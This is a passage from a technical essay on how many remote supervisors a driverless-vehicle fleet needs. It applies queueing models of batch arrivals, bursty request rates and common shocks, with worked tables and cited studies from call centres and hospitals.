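The first application was a fleet of driverless taxis. Each taxi drove 70,000 miles a year and disengaged once every 5,205 miles, the rate GM Cruise reported for San Francisco in 2018. Each task took one minute, batch sizes varied, and the desk could be full at most 0.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 taxis, even batches of around 500 tasks required no more operators than taxis, and larger fleets needed fewer operators per taxi.

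For the ten US metropolitan areas with the most driving, Daw and colleagues took mileage from a national travel survey and assumed that every vehicle drove itself and disengaged once every 11,154 miles, Waymo's rate in 2018. They assigned 6.1 percent of each day's miles to the busiest hour, based on New York taxi data. They kept the one-minute tasks and the 0.1 percent target but used batches of fixed size.

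Multiplying the published ratios in the table by the batch size gives the number of operators. For batches of 100, New York's ratio of 27.1 means 2,710 operators. The load, also in batches, follows from the ratio and the published utilisation. The last column uses the normal approximation that Daw and colleagues give elsewhere in the same paper.

| Metropolitan area | Miles a year (billions) | Load | Published ratio, desk not full | Published ratio, whole batch served | Normal approximation, desk not full |
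|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 93.5 | 23.7 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 34.3 |
| Los Angeles | 71.8 | 18.1 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| Dallas | 50.2 | 12.7 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Chicago | 49.3 | 12.5 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Atlanta | 42.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Houston | 42.4 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 17.9 |
| Washington | 41.2 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| Minneapolis | 34.5 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
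| Philadelphia | 32.8 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Phoenix | 31.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 14.1 |

The published ratios look too low for a 0.1 percent target. In the large-batch limit the variance is half the load, which gives New York a standard deviation of 3.4 batches. A ratio of 27.1 is only one standard deviation above the load, and a desk with that buffer would be full about a fifth of the time. Meeting the target would take a ratio of roughly 34. The numerical method may be the cause, because it approximates a sharp threshold by adding up exponential curves. Planners should recalculate the table before using it.

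The pattern across cities still holds after the correction. Los Angeles has a little over twice as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only about 1.8 times as many operators, using either the published ratios or the approximation. The number of operators needed therefore grows less than linearly with the rate of batches, for the same reason as with single requests.

Increasing the batch size brings no such saving. The ratios do not depend on *n*, so doubling the batch size while batches keep coming at the same rate exactly doubles the staff. In the invented fleet, going from batches of 9 to batches of 49 raised the staff by only 71 percent because larger batches came less often, which kept the load at 50. In the ten-city calculation, larger batches bring more work, and the buffer grows in proportion to the load.

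### Does the batch grow with the fleet?

Later drafts of the paper, retitled *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches*, study growth in both the arrival rate and the size of batches. A fleet's total request rate can grow tenfold because ten times as many batches arrive, because each batch is ten times as large, or through a mixture of the two. The buffer grows with the square root of the load if only the arrival rate increases, and in direct proportion to the load if only the batch size does. Mixtures fall in between, and as long as the arrival rate accounts for some of the growth, a normal approximation works once the load is large enough.

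Applying the same arithmetic to the invented fleet shows how much the number of supervisors depends on this. The supervisor counts come from the square-root rule with peakedness, so their absolute values are somewhat low.

| Vehicles | Batch size | Offered load | Supervisors | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9 | 50 | 87 | 34 |
| 30,000 | 9 | 500 | 617 | 49 |
| 30,000 | 90 | 500 | 851 | 35 |

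The larger fleet needs far fewer people per car if the batch size stays at nine, but nearly all of that saving disappears if batches grow with the fleet.

Even small batches raise staffing needs at a very large desk. In simulations with 100,000 customers arriving per unit of time, Daw and colleagues found that batches of ten required almost 700 more workers than single arrivals for the same performance. When nearly all of the traffic came from the size of the batches rather than their frequency, the desk had close to twice the staff and still performed worse.

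They conclude that if the number of tasks in each incident grows with the fleet, remote assistance will be proportionally no more economical than safety drivers in the cars. That goes further than the mathematics, which shows only that the number of vehicles per supervisor stops improving. It can stop at 35, as in the last row of the table, which is still far better than one vehicle per safety driver.

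The journal version, published in *Management Science* (2025), keeps the large-batch theory but applies it to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City, where positive tests reached the tracers in batches. Daw and colleagues warn that a service with large batches can have low utilisation and still keep people waiting. The tracing agency had hired more staff than nationally recommended, and they find that this brought significant benefits. They also find that the agency might have done even better by changing the pattern in which test results arrived. A fleet operator could try something similar by warning cars of a closed road before they all stop at it, or by spacing out requests that can safely wait.

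Further work has concentrated on the mathematics. *Non-Stationary Queues with Batch Arrivals* (Daw, Fralix and Pender, 2020) analyzes batch rates that change over time, with staffing as the motivation. A companion paper, *Establishing Convergence of Infinite-Server Queues with Batch Arrivals to Shot-Noise Processes*, examines in more detail the link between queues with unlimited servers and shot-noise processes in the large-batch limit.

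### From one car's tasks to many stopped cars

In the model, 50 tasks from one car put the same load on the desk as one task each from 50 cars, provided that the tasks arrive together and each needs its own supervisor. Daw and colleagues mention platoons of cars travelling close together as another source of batches. The finding that a buffer must allow for batch size, and can leave most supervisors idle most of the time, should therefore also apply to batches from many cars.

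Other parts apply less well to stopped vehicles. An engineer chooses how many simulated futures a car sends out and can reduce the number when the desk is busy, but cannot choose how many cars are behind a fallen tree. There is also no particular reason for the number of simulated futures to grow with the fleet, whereas a road closure will catch more of a company's cars if the company has more on that road. Batches that grow with the fleet, which are the unfavourable case, are therefore more likely for stopped vehicles than for the system Daw and colleagues had in mind.

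The consequences of an incomplete answer also differ. A car that sends out 100 simulated futures and gets 90 answers back in time has lost some protection against unlikely events. If 100 cars stop and only 90 get help, ten are still standing in the road. The stricter of the two targets therefore suits vehicles that cannot wait safely, but it is also the one for which large batches add most to the number of supervisors needed.

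A group of vehicles may need less work than its size suggests. If one detour solves the problem for the whole group, supervisors handle the batch as a single request, and both the load and the peakedness fall. But the model doesn't account for cars that block one another and so need help in a certain order.

It also assumes that batches arrive independently and that the rest of the fleet operates normally. These assumptions are reasonable for closed roads and fallen trees in different parts of a city, but poor for a city-wide failure, where there is only one batch and no meaningful long-run average.

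### Handling times that move together

Requests in a batch often share a cause, so they may take similar lengths of time. If the first car at a confusing junction needs eight minutes of help, the second may too. The formula *z* = (*b* + 1)/2 instead assumes that handling times are independent, so some supervisors become free almost at once while others continue.

In the extreme case, all the requests in a batch take exactly the same time, so the batch occupies *b* supervisors until it finishes. The number of batches in progress is then Poisson with mean *a*/*b*, and each contributes *b*, so the variance is *b*² × *a*/*b* = *ab* and the peakedness is *b*, nearly double the earlier value. For the invented fleet, the staffing given by the square-root rule rises from 87 supervisors to 100 with batches of nine, and from 133 to 166 with batches of 49. Constant handling times have the same effect,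 even if the requests are unrelated, because they also make all the requests in a batch finish together. More regular handling times shortened the wait in the warehouse, but part of that benefit is lost when requests come in batches.

In *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*, Pang and Whitt analyse the cases between these extremes for large systems and allow the arrival rate of batches to change over time. A related paper, *The Impact of Dependent Service Times on Large-Scale Service Systems*, finds that dependence between service times leaves the average number of busy servers unchanged but alters the variance, and therefore the number of staff required. A company could therefore measure its average load correctly and still misjudge how many supervisors it needs.

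Daw and colleagues explored the question by simulation. They used batches of 1,000 tasks, 1,500 operators and exponential handling times, and kept the arrival times of the batches the same in every run so that only the handling times differed. Each task had a probability ρ of depending on others in its batch, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. They tried three kinds of dependence:

- The task took exactly as long as the first task in the batch.
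- It took as long as the task just before it.
- It took the average of all the earlier tasks' times.

For ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, copying the previous task changed the queue much less than the other two methods did. A run of copies ends as soon as one task gets a fresh time, so even at ρ = 0.9 a typical run is only about ten tasks long, and a batch of 1,000 contains around a hundred runs. Copying the first task makes the whole batch depend on one random time. If that task is slow, about half the batch is slow with it at ρ = 0.5.

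For stopped vehicles, the first pattern seems the most realistic when they all face the same obstacle, and the second could describe a line of cars in which neighbours have similar views of the scene. Daw and colleagues simulated how the queue moved in individual runs but did not convert the results into staffing levels. They also cite experiments with crowdsourced driving decisions in which people took very different amounts of time over the same simulated scene, and the best decisions often came from the slowest people. If remote supervisors vary as much, handling times for requests with a shared cause will be only weakly correlated, and the number of staff needed will be closer to the lower figures than to the upper ones.

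## Request rates that rise and fall together

A burst of requests, unlike a batch, can last for minutes or hours, so the number of staff needed depends on both its length and its peak rate.

Two numbers describe how the request rate varies. The relative spread, *v*, is the rate's standard deviation divided by its mean. The persistence, τ, is how long a high or low rate tends to last. If the invented fleet still averages 25 requests a minute, but with made-up values of *v* = 0.3 and τ = 30 minutes, the rate often strays to 17.5 or 32.5 a minute. The correlation between the rate now and the rate later falls to 0.37 after half an hour and to 0.14 after an hour.

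### Three models of a moving rate

In a Markov-modulated Poisson process, the request rate switches between fixed levels at random times. The invented fleet might send 17.5 requests a minute in dry weather and 32.5 in wet weather, with each dry or wet spell lasting an hour on average. That gives exactly *v* = 0.3 and τ = 30 minutes. *A large deviations principle for infinite-server queues in a random environment* (2015) studies a version of this model in which the background state also changes how much work each job needs and how fast the servers work, as rain might.

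The Markov-modulated process is a special case of the Cox process. In a Cox process, the outside influence can change the rate smoothly as well as in jumps, and requests arrive independently once the rate is known. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a Cox process whose rate varies randomly but always drifts back towards its average.

In a Hawkes process, each request raises the rate of later requests. Air travel has both kinds of clustering. Daw and Pender (2017), in *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes*, note that bad weather cancels many flights, and that one plane's mechanical fault can cancel a string of later flights that needed the same plane.

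### From spread and persistence to peakedness

The calculation for a Cox process starts with unlimited supervisors, as in the definition of peakedness. If we knew how the rate had moved, the number of requests in progress would be Poisson. Its mean, *M*, would depend on recent rates, each weighted by the chance that a request from that time is still in progress. With exponential handling times of mean *s*, a request from *u* minutes ago is still in progress with probability e^(−*u*/*s*), so

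*M* = ∫ rate(*t* − *u*) × e^(−*u*/*s*) d*u*

The average of *M* is the offered load, *a*. The variance of the number in progress is the ordinary Poisson variance, *a*, plus the variance of *M*.

For two moments *d* minutes apart, the covariance of the rate is λ²*v*²e^(−*d*/τ), where λ is the average rate. The variance of *M* adds this up over every pair of past moments, with the same weights:

Var(*M*) = λ²*v*² × 2 ∫ e^(−2*u*/*s*) d*u* × ∫ e^(−*d*/*s* − *d*/τ) d*d*

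The first integral is *s*/2 and the second is *s*τ/(τ + *s*). Since λ*s* = *a*, the result is *a*²*v*²τ/(τ + *s*). Adding *a* and dividing by *a* gives the peakedness:

*z* = 1 + *a v*² τ/(τ + *s*)

Hong and colleagues reach the same expression for the rate's contribution. For the invented fleet, *a* is 50 and *s* is 2 minutes, so *z* = 1 + 50 × 0.09 × 30/32 = 5.2. The square-root rule with a 1 percent target then gives

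*c* = 50 + 2.33 × √(5.2 × 50) ≈ 88

supervisors, compared with 67 for a steady rate. The buffer rises from 33 percent of the load to 75 percent.

### The effect of burst length

The fraction τ/(τ + *s*) compares how long the fluctuations last with the handling time. In the table, the load stays at 50 and the spread at 0.3, and only the persistence changes.

| Persistence | Peakedness | Supervisors by the rule |
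|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1.2 | 69 |
| 30 seconds | 1.9 | 73 |
| 2 minutes | 3.3 | 80 |
| 30 minutes | 5.2 | 88 |
| 8 hours | 5.5 | 89 |

The requests in progress at any moment arrived over the last few minutes. If the rate rises and falls many times in that period, the highs and lows average out. If it stays high for half an hour, nearly every request in progress arrived at the high rate, and the desk has the workload of a larger fleet until the burst ends. Heemskerk, van Leeuwaarden and Mandjes (2016), in *Scaling limits for infinite-server systems in a random environment*, proved a similar result for a rate that takes a new random value at fixed intervals. In their model, rapid changes hardly affect the system, but slow ones fundamentally change its behaviour.

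The last two rows of the table are nearly equal because the formula assumes unlimited supervisors, so no backlog can form. When the number of supervisors is limited, a long burst does much more harm than a short one. Suppose 67 supervisors, who can clear 33.5 requests a minute, receive 40 a minute. After two minutes, 13 more cars are waiting. After half an hour, 195 more are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits nearly six minutes.

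Even when a fleet meets a 1 percent target, long bursts concentrate the time when every supervisor is busy into fewer, longer stretches. With a steady request rate and 68 supervisors, these stretches last about 7 seconds on average and are scattered through the day. When the rate changes slowly, the same 1 percent, about seven hours a month, might fall on a handful of wet evenings.

The figure of 88 is also too low because it leaves out the backlog. Hayward's approximation, which did better than the rule for moderate batches, gives about 95. To test how large such errors can be, Hong and colleagues simulated a desk with ten-minute calls, a call rate that stayed high or low for about ten hours, and a target of 5 percent of callers having to wait.

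| Calls per hour | Offered load | Staff by the ordinary square-root rule | Callers who waited | Staff that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25 | 34 | about 30% | 42 |
| 600 | 100 | 117 | about 40% | 147 |
| 2,400 | 400 | 433 | about 50% | 532 |

At the largest desk, the formula based on unlimited servers gave 504 people, which was still too few. The experiment shows that the ordinary rule can fail badly when the call rate changes, and that the failure gets worse as the desk grows. However, the simulated calls came from the same model that Hong and colleagues used to derive their rule, so the experiment does not show that real calls behave this way.

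### Why a bigger fleet saves so little

Under Poisson arrivals, making the fleet ten times larger cuts the buffer from 33 to 10 percent of the load. Most of that reduction disappears if the whole fleet shares the same weather.

| Vehicles | Offered load | Supervisors, steady rate | Buffer | Supervisors, moving rate | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 11 | 104% | 12 | 124% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 67 | 33% | 88 | 75% |
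| 30,000 | 500 | 552 | 10% | 842 | 68% |
| 300,000 | 5,000 | 5,165 | 3% | 8,383 | 68% |

With a load of 500, the peakedness is 1 + 500 × 0.09 × 30/32 = 43.2, so the standard deviation is √(43.2 × 500), or 147, compared with 22 under a steady rate. Adding cars averages out their unrelated problems but not the effect of shared weather. As the fleet grows, the buffer as a fraction of the load approaches 2.33 × *v* × √(τ/(τ + *s*)), or 68 percent. One supervisor can therefore cover at most about 36 cars, even in a very large fleet. Under a steady rate, that limit would be 60.

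At the smallest desk, the changing request rate adds only one person to the required staff, because ordinary Poisson variation is already large. A small pilot staffed by a standard formula could therefore run smoothly without showing what will happen after expansion.

Adding cities saves more staff than adding the same number of cars to one city. If the 30,000 vehicles are in ten cities with unrelated weather, the relative spread of their combined rate falls by a factor of √10, to about 0.095. The peakedness returns to 5.2, and one shared desk needs about 619 supervisors instead of 842.

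### Frequent drizzle and rare storms

The formula uses only the size and persistence of the fluctuations, so it can't distinguish frequent mild bursts from rare severe ones. Comparing two switching fleets with the same average load, spread and persistence shows how much the difference between them matters.

One fleet spends half its time in dry weather, with a load of 35, and half in wet weather, with a load of 65. Its supervisors are almost never all busy in dry weather, so they can all be busy 2 percent of the time in wet weather and still average 1 percent overall. This takes about 83 supervisors.

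The other has a load of 46.6 for 95 percent of the time and 115.4 during storms, which last about half an hour on average and come roughly every ten hours. The desk needs about 127 supervisors, even though it can be full for a fifth of the storm time and still meet the 1 percent target. These calculations assume that the desk settles quickly after each change in load, which is reasonable when handling takes two minutes.

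Even with 127 people, the target doesn't capture all of the waiting. Storms take up 5 percent of the time but bring 11.5 percent of the requests, so about 2.4 percent of all requests have to wait. A company that expects rare, severe bursts should plan for the burst instead of relying on *v*.

### How the counting window changes the answer

A company with a log of request times can look for clustering without knowing its cause. It divides the log into windows of equal length, counts the requests in each, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, called the index of dispersion, is 1 for Poisson arrivals at a constant rate, whatever the window length, but it depends on the window length when the rate changes over time.

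Hong and colleagues derive the index for their model. In terms of the spread and persistence, it is

*I*(*t*) = 1 + 2λ*v*²τ × [1 − (τ/*t*)(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))]

for a window of length *t*. With 25 requests a minute, *v* = 0.3 and τ = 30 minutes, it gives:

| Window | Index of dispersion |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.4 |
| 1 minute | 3.2 |
| 2 minutes | 5.4 |
| 10 minutes | 21 |
| 1 hour | 78 |
| 8 hours | 128 |

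A ten-second window contains only about four requests, so ordinary variation in the count hides changes in the rate. A longer window contains more requests that share the same high or low rate, so their excess accumulates. Once the window is much longer than a burst, high and low rates begin to offset each other within it, and the index levels off at 136.

For staffing, the window should match the handling time. If every request takes exactly two minutes, the requests in progress are those that arrived in the last two minutes. Daw and Pender use this identity to analyse queues with fixed handling times. In this case, the peakedness equals the index for a two-minute window, which is 5.4, close to the 5.2 for exponential handling times.

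Using a different window can lead to an expensive staffing mistake. A manager who took the hourly index of 78 as the peakedness would hire 195 supervisors, while one who took the ten-second index would conclude that the requests were almost independent and hire 70.

Real call records show the same growth. *Neural Diffusion Intensity Models for Point Process Data* (2026) analyses records from an unnamed US bank that receives up to 300,000 calls a day. The variance of the bank's ten-minute call counts is more than ten times the mean. Unlike the variance of Poisson counts, it does not grow in proportion to the length of the window. The extra variability in calls also makes the queue length more variable.

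### Requests that trigger further requests

In the Hawkes model that Daw and Pender study, each request raises the rate by an amount α, and the increase then decays at rate β. One request therefore triggers α/β others directly, on average. This number is the branching ratio. Over long windows, the variance divided by the mean approaches

β²/(β − α)² = 1/(1 − α/β)²

A branching ratio of 0.8 gives 1/0.2² = 25. With a ratio of 0.5 the result is 4, and with 0.9 it is 100.

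Grouping the requests into families helps explain the value of 25. An original request triggers 0.8 others on average, these trigger 0.64 more, and so on, so the average family has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 requests. If every family had exactly five requests, the ratio would be 5. But many families have only one request and a few are very large, so the variance of family size is 100. The average squared size is therefore 100 + 5² = 125, and dividing by the average size gives 25.

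The peakedness is lower than 25 because the requests in a family do not all stay in progress together. It also depends on how quickly one request leads to the next. For the invented fleet, with a branching ratio of 0.8 and the load still at 50, the model gives:

| Average delay before a triggered request | Peakedness | Supervisors by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 110 |
| 30 seconds | 6.3 | 92 |
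| 2 minutes | 3.0 | 79 |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 | 70 |

A fleet needs fewer supervisors when requests take longer to trigger further requests, because the delay spreads the same number of requests over more time. Longer spells of rain have the opposite effect because they bring more requests in total.

Fleet size also has a different effect when requests trigger one another than when vehicles share the same weather. If each request triggers as many others in a larger fleet as in a smaller one, the peakedness does not change and the square-root saving remains. With two-minute delays, 30,000 vehicles would need about 590 supervisors, compared with 842 for shared weather. But putting more cars on the same streets could raise the branching ratio, because each stopped car would have more of the company's cars behind it.

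Only five of the invented fleet's 25 requests a minute would be original. Halving the branching ratio would cut the total to 8.3 a minute, so preventing cars from blocking one another would reduce both the load and the clustering. Freeing the first car quickly might help prevent this blocking. The standard model leaves out that effect because its branching ratio doesn't depend on how long a car waits for help. On a real street, slow responses from supervisors could raise the ratio. In Daw and Pender's equations, the average rate grows without limit if the ratio reaches 1, and exponentially if it exceeds 1.

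*Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* (2017) lists neurons, earthquakes and riots among the subjects studied with Hawkes processes, and describes their use in queueing as largely unexplored. No fleet has published the request times needed to estimate its branching ratio.

### Predictable peaks are cheaper

If the invented fleet sends 17.5 requests a minute for half of each day and 32.5 for the other half, its spread is 0.3. If the busy half always starts at noon, the manager can schedule 49 supervisors in the morning and 84 in the afternoon, for an average of 66.5, almost the same number a steady rate would require. When the same two rates alternate without warning, the desk needs about 83 supervisors all day.

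The unpredictable part is what remains after the manager has accounted for everything known in advance. The manager may know the date of a concert, for example, but not how many cars will need help. To measure this remaining variation, researchers compare the same time slot on similar days. Hong and colleagues did this for New York City's 311 line, which takes calls about city services, by comparing each ten-minute slot across 96 weekdays in 2017. The counts still varied much more than Poisson counts would, particularly between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m.

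Scheduling supervisors by time of day does not remove this variation. According to *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020), the square-root rule tends to be overoptimistic when the arrival rate is uncertain. The paper develops a rule that allows for daily patterns, random rates and correlation between one period and the next.

### What call centres and hospitals show

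The best evidence on how variation grows with volume comes from call centres and hospitals. Researchers plot the standard deviation of arrival counts against their mean, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 0.5 means variation grows as the square root of volume, as with Poisson arrivals, while a slope of 1 means it grows in proportion to volume, as with the effect of rain on the invented fleet.

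*Uncertainty in the Demand for Service* (Maman, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2010) measured the slope for an Israeli bank over 263 ordinary weekdays and for the emergency department of Rambam hospital over 194 weeks. The bank's calls followed one line before 10:30 a.m. and another afterwards, so the bank has two slopes for each window. The last column shows how much the buffer would grow if the load grew tenfold and the buffer followed the same slope.

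| Service | Window | Slope | Buffer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 1 hour | about 0.5 | 3.2 |
| New York 311 | 10 minutes | 0.61 | 4.0 |
| Israeli bank | 5 minutes | 0.72 and 0.79 | 5.3 and 6.2 |
| Israeli bank | 30 minutes | 0.80 and 0.88 | 6.3 and 7.5 |

Real services seem to lie between the two extremes, and the hospital is close to the Poisson end. The slope also rises with the length of the window, a dependence that Maman and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. So a planner who used the bank's half-hour slope for a desk with two-minute requests would probably overestimate the buffer.

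A bigger difficulty in applying these slopes to fleets is that they compare quiet and busy hours at one organisation, rather than small and large fleets. Variation might grow almost in proportion to fleet size if a company doubles its cars in one city, but much more slowly if it expands to new cities.

The bank's figures also suggest a realistic spread of about 0.2. For a half-hour that averages 1,000 calls, the fitted lines give a standard deviation of 18 to 23 percent of the mean. Poisson calls would give 3 percent. Some of that spread may be seasonal change that a manager could forecast. Using 0.2 instead of 0.3 would reduce the invented fleet's staff from 88 to 78, or from 842 to about 731 with ten times as many cars. Maman and colleagues left holidays out of the bank's data and five weeks of war out of the hospital's, so their slopes describe only ordinary variation.

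### Choosing staff before the rate is known

*Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism* (Whitt, 2005) treats the request rate as random but fixed for a period much longer than a call, such as half an hour when calls take five minutes. Variation in the rate is then likely to matter more than the timing of individual calls, so Whitt's simplest method ignores that timing. It assumes that if the load exceeds the number of people present, the excess callers give up, and that otherwise everyone gets an answer. A desk with 55 supervisors and a load of 65 would lose 10/65, or about 15 percent, of its requests.

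The number of supervisors present may also be uncertain. Whitt notes that weather could affect both absences and calls. A snowstorm might increase calls for help from cars while keeping some supervisors from reaching the operations centre.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, examine when uncertainty about the rate outweighs ordinary fluctuation. In the peakedness formula for long bursts, the two are equal when *v* = 1/√*a*. This threshold is 14 percent for a load of 50 and 1.4 percent for a load of 5,000, so the square-root rule is safe for a very large desk only if the forecast is extremely accurate.

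When the uncertainty dominates, Bassamboo and colleagues find that the square-root logic fails but a "newsvendor" calculation is surprisingly accurate. The name comes from a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller stops buying when the cost of another copy equals the expected loss from not having it. If being one supervisor short for an hour costs 20 times a supervisor's hourly pay, the desk should be short one-twentieth of the time, or 5 percent. If the load is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 15, the desk then needs 50 + 1.64 × 15, or about 75 supervisors. If the shortage costs 100 times the hourly pay, it needs about 85.

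*Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, Armony and Ward, 2014) analyses a call centre that sets its own staff before it knows the arrival rate, then sends some calls to an outside firm once it does. A fleet operator could do this only if the outside supervisors already knew its vehicles.

*Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) studies a manager who schedules base staff in advance and adds more expensive surge staff just before each shift. The method simulates many possible shifts beforehand and stores the best decisions in a table, so the manager only has to look up the decision for the forecast rate. In a nurse-staffing case based on real data, costs were 8 to 13 percent lower with this method than with a leading formula for the same problem.

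Suppose each shift in the invented fleet has a load of either 35 or 65, with equal probability, and the manager learns which just before the shift starts. Scheduling 84 supervisors for every shift covers either load. If surge staff earn 1.5 times the regular wage, scheduling 49 supervisors and adding 35 when the load is 65 costs, on average, as much as about 75 regular supervisors, a saving of 10 percent. If surge staff earn double, there is no saving.

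Yang and Shen assume that the manager knows the coming rate exactly and that it stays constant throughout the shift. Neither assumption holds for bursts that last half an hour. With τ = 30 minutes, knowing the current rate reduces the uncertainty about the rate ten minutes ahead from 30 percent to 21 percent, but the uncertainty about the rate an hour ahead only to 29.7 percent. If it takes an hour to bring in extra people, almost the whole buffer for such bursts must therefore be on duty before the bursts start.

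## One cause that stops many vehicles

A city-wide power cut may happen once in several years, which is too rare for methods based on long-run averages, such as the large-batch limit that Daw and colleagues derived. It is easier to follow a single event from the moment the vehicles stop until the last one moves again.

### How fast the backlog clears

Suppose a common shock stops 600 of the invented fleet's 3,000 vehicles at the same moment, with 67 supervisors on duty. Ordinary requests keep 50 of them busy on average, which leaves 17 to work on the backlog. At two minutes per request, those 17 clear 8.5 vehicles a minute, so the desk needs 600/8.5, or about 71 minutes, to catch up. If *K* vehicles stop and the handling time is *s*,

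clearing time = *K* × *s* / (*c* − *a*)

The clearing time therefore depends on the staffing buffer and not on the total staff.

The formula is a fluid model, which treats the backlog like water draining from a tank. *Minimizing mortality in a mass casualty event* (Cohen, Mandelbaum and Zychlinski, 2014) uses a fluid model to divide surgeons between two treatment stations after an attack or a train crash. The model's forecasts nearly always fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of simulations with random arrivals and treatment times. Randomness also matters fairly little for the invented fleet, because every supervisor stays busy while the backlog lasts. If handling times are exponentially distributed, the clearing time of 71 minutes has a standard deviation of about 8 minutes.

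A bigger uncertainty is how many other requests come in meanwhile. The 71-minute figure assumes that they continue at 25 a minute, but a car standing still cannot run into a new problem. If the 600 cars make no other requests until the event is over, the ordinary load falls to 40 supervisors. That leaves 27 for the backlog, who clear it in 44 minutes.

If each car goes back to work as soon as it gets help, the answer lies in between. Stickels, Nadarajah and colleagues (2022), in *Aortic stenosis post-COVID-19*, give a formula that fits this case. They modelled 4,989 patients in England whose heart-valve treatment the pandemic had delayed. That backlog shrank through extra operations and also because patients died while waiting. The clearing time is

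*t* = ln(1 + *K*μ/*e*) / μ

where *e* is the spare capacity and μ is the rate at which each waiting case reduces the backlog without being treated. In the invented fleet, *e* is 8.5 vehicles a minute. Each waiting car spares the desk one ordinary request every 120 minutes, so μ is 1/120 and the clearing time is about 56 minutes.

The same formula applies when waiting cars solve their own problems. If they did so after 30 minutes on average, and other requests kept arriving at 25 a minute, the backlog would clear in about 36 minutes.

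### Who waits

The 17 spare supervisors immediately start on 17 of the stopped cars, and the other 583 wait. If supervisors answer requests in order of arrival, they reach the last of these cars after about 17 minutes. But ordinary requests keep joining the back of the queue, and about 1,700 of them arrive before the queue empties, so most of the vehicles that wait because of the shock were not stopped by it.

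If supervisors answered the ordinary requests first, only the 583 cars would wait, but they would wait 34 minutes on average, and the last would wait 69 minutes. In either order, vehicles wait about 20,000 minutes in total. This total grows roughly with the square of *K*, because doubling the number of stopped vehicles doubles both the length of the queue and the time it takes to clear.

### Staffing for a deadline

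Rearranging the first formula gives the staff needed to clear the backlog within a time *T*:

*c* = *a* + *K* × *s* / *T*

For 600 stopped vehicles, this gives:

| Clear within | Supervisors if other requests continue | Supervisors if stopped cars make no other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 80 |
| 20 minutes | 110 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 170 | 160 |
| 5 minutes | 290 | 280 |
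| 2 minutes | 650 | 640 |

Halving the time allowed to clear the backlog doubles the number of supervisors needed for it. If the deadline is two minutes, which equals the handling time, every stopped car needs its own supervisor. A desk of 170 supervisors could clear the backlog in ten minutes, but on an ordinary day each would be busy only 29 percent of the time.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to calculate how many repair robots a data centre in orbit needs. It adds the random workload to the work of a planned hardware replacement, spread over the time allowed, and divides the total by a planning utilisation of 0.6 to 0.7 so that the robots are never fully booked. Dividing the staff needed for the ten-minute deadline by 0.65 would raise it from 170 to 262. That would be more than a backlog requires,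 since supervisors can reasonably be busy for the whole ten minutes.

Some organisations set emergency capacity as a percentage of normal capacity. Israel's health ministry, for example, sets a hospital's surge capacity at 20 percent of its beds, according to Cohen and colleagues. Applying the same percentage to the desk would raise it from 67 supervisors to 80 and cut the clearing time from 71 minutes to 40. Whether that is enough depends on *K*, which is not part of the rule.

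### A bigger fleet gains nothing

A power cut that stops 600 cars in a fleet of 3,000 would stop about 6,000 if the company had ten times as many cars in the same city. When a shock hits a fixed share of the fleet, both *K* and *a* grow in proportion to the number of vehicles, so the required staff grows in proportion too. The table's figures are for a shock that stops a fifth of the fleet.

| Vehicles | Stopped | Staff for a 1% chance of waiting, no shock | Staff to clear in ten minutes | Vehicles per supervisor with that staff |
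|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 12 | 17 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 68 | 170 | 18 |
| 30,000 | 6,000 | 555 | 1,700 | 18 |

The smallest fleet needs only five more people than Erlang's formula gives, because its buffer is already large, while the largest needs three times its ordinary staff. A company that takes the savings in the third column as it grows becomes steadily less able to handle a shock. Clearing 6,000 vehicles with 555 supervisors would take 218 minutes, compared with about 67 minutes for 600 vehicles with 68 supervisors.

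Pooling restores most of the saving if shocks are local. Suppose the 30,000 vehicles are spread across ten cities, and a power cut stops 600 of them in one city. Ten separate desks would need 170 people each, or 1,700 in total. A shared desk would need 500 people for the ordinary load and 120 for the backlog, or 620 in total. That is 65 more than the ordinary target requires, and each supervisor would cover 48 vehicles.

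The shared desk would miss its deadline if two cities had power cuts at the same time. If each city had one power cut a year, independently of the others, two would begin within the same hour only about once a century. The saving also requires every supervisor to be able to help in every city. Stickels and colleagues model England's health service as a single waiting list and warn that clearing the list takes longer if patients and capacity are in different places.

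Pooling does not reduce the number of supervisors needed when all the cities are hit by the same cause, such as a faulty software update. If all ten lost a fifth of their vehicles together, the shared desk would need the full 1,700. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* makes a similar point about spare robots. If separate breakdowns leave enough robots working 99.95 percent of the time, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that disables them all lowers this to 99.85 percent, and adding robots of the same kind cannot raise it above 99.9 percent. A network fault that cuts off the operations centre would limit a support desk in the same way, however many supervisors it had.

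### How much has a shared cause?

Reliability engineers have models for a single cause that disables several machines, which they call common-cause failure. The simplest splits each machine's failure rate into a part for independent failures and a part for events that disable the whole group. The second part, as a fraction of the total, is the beta factor:

β = λ_common / (λ_independent + λ_common)

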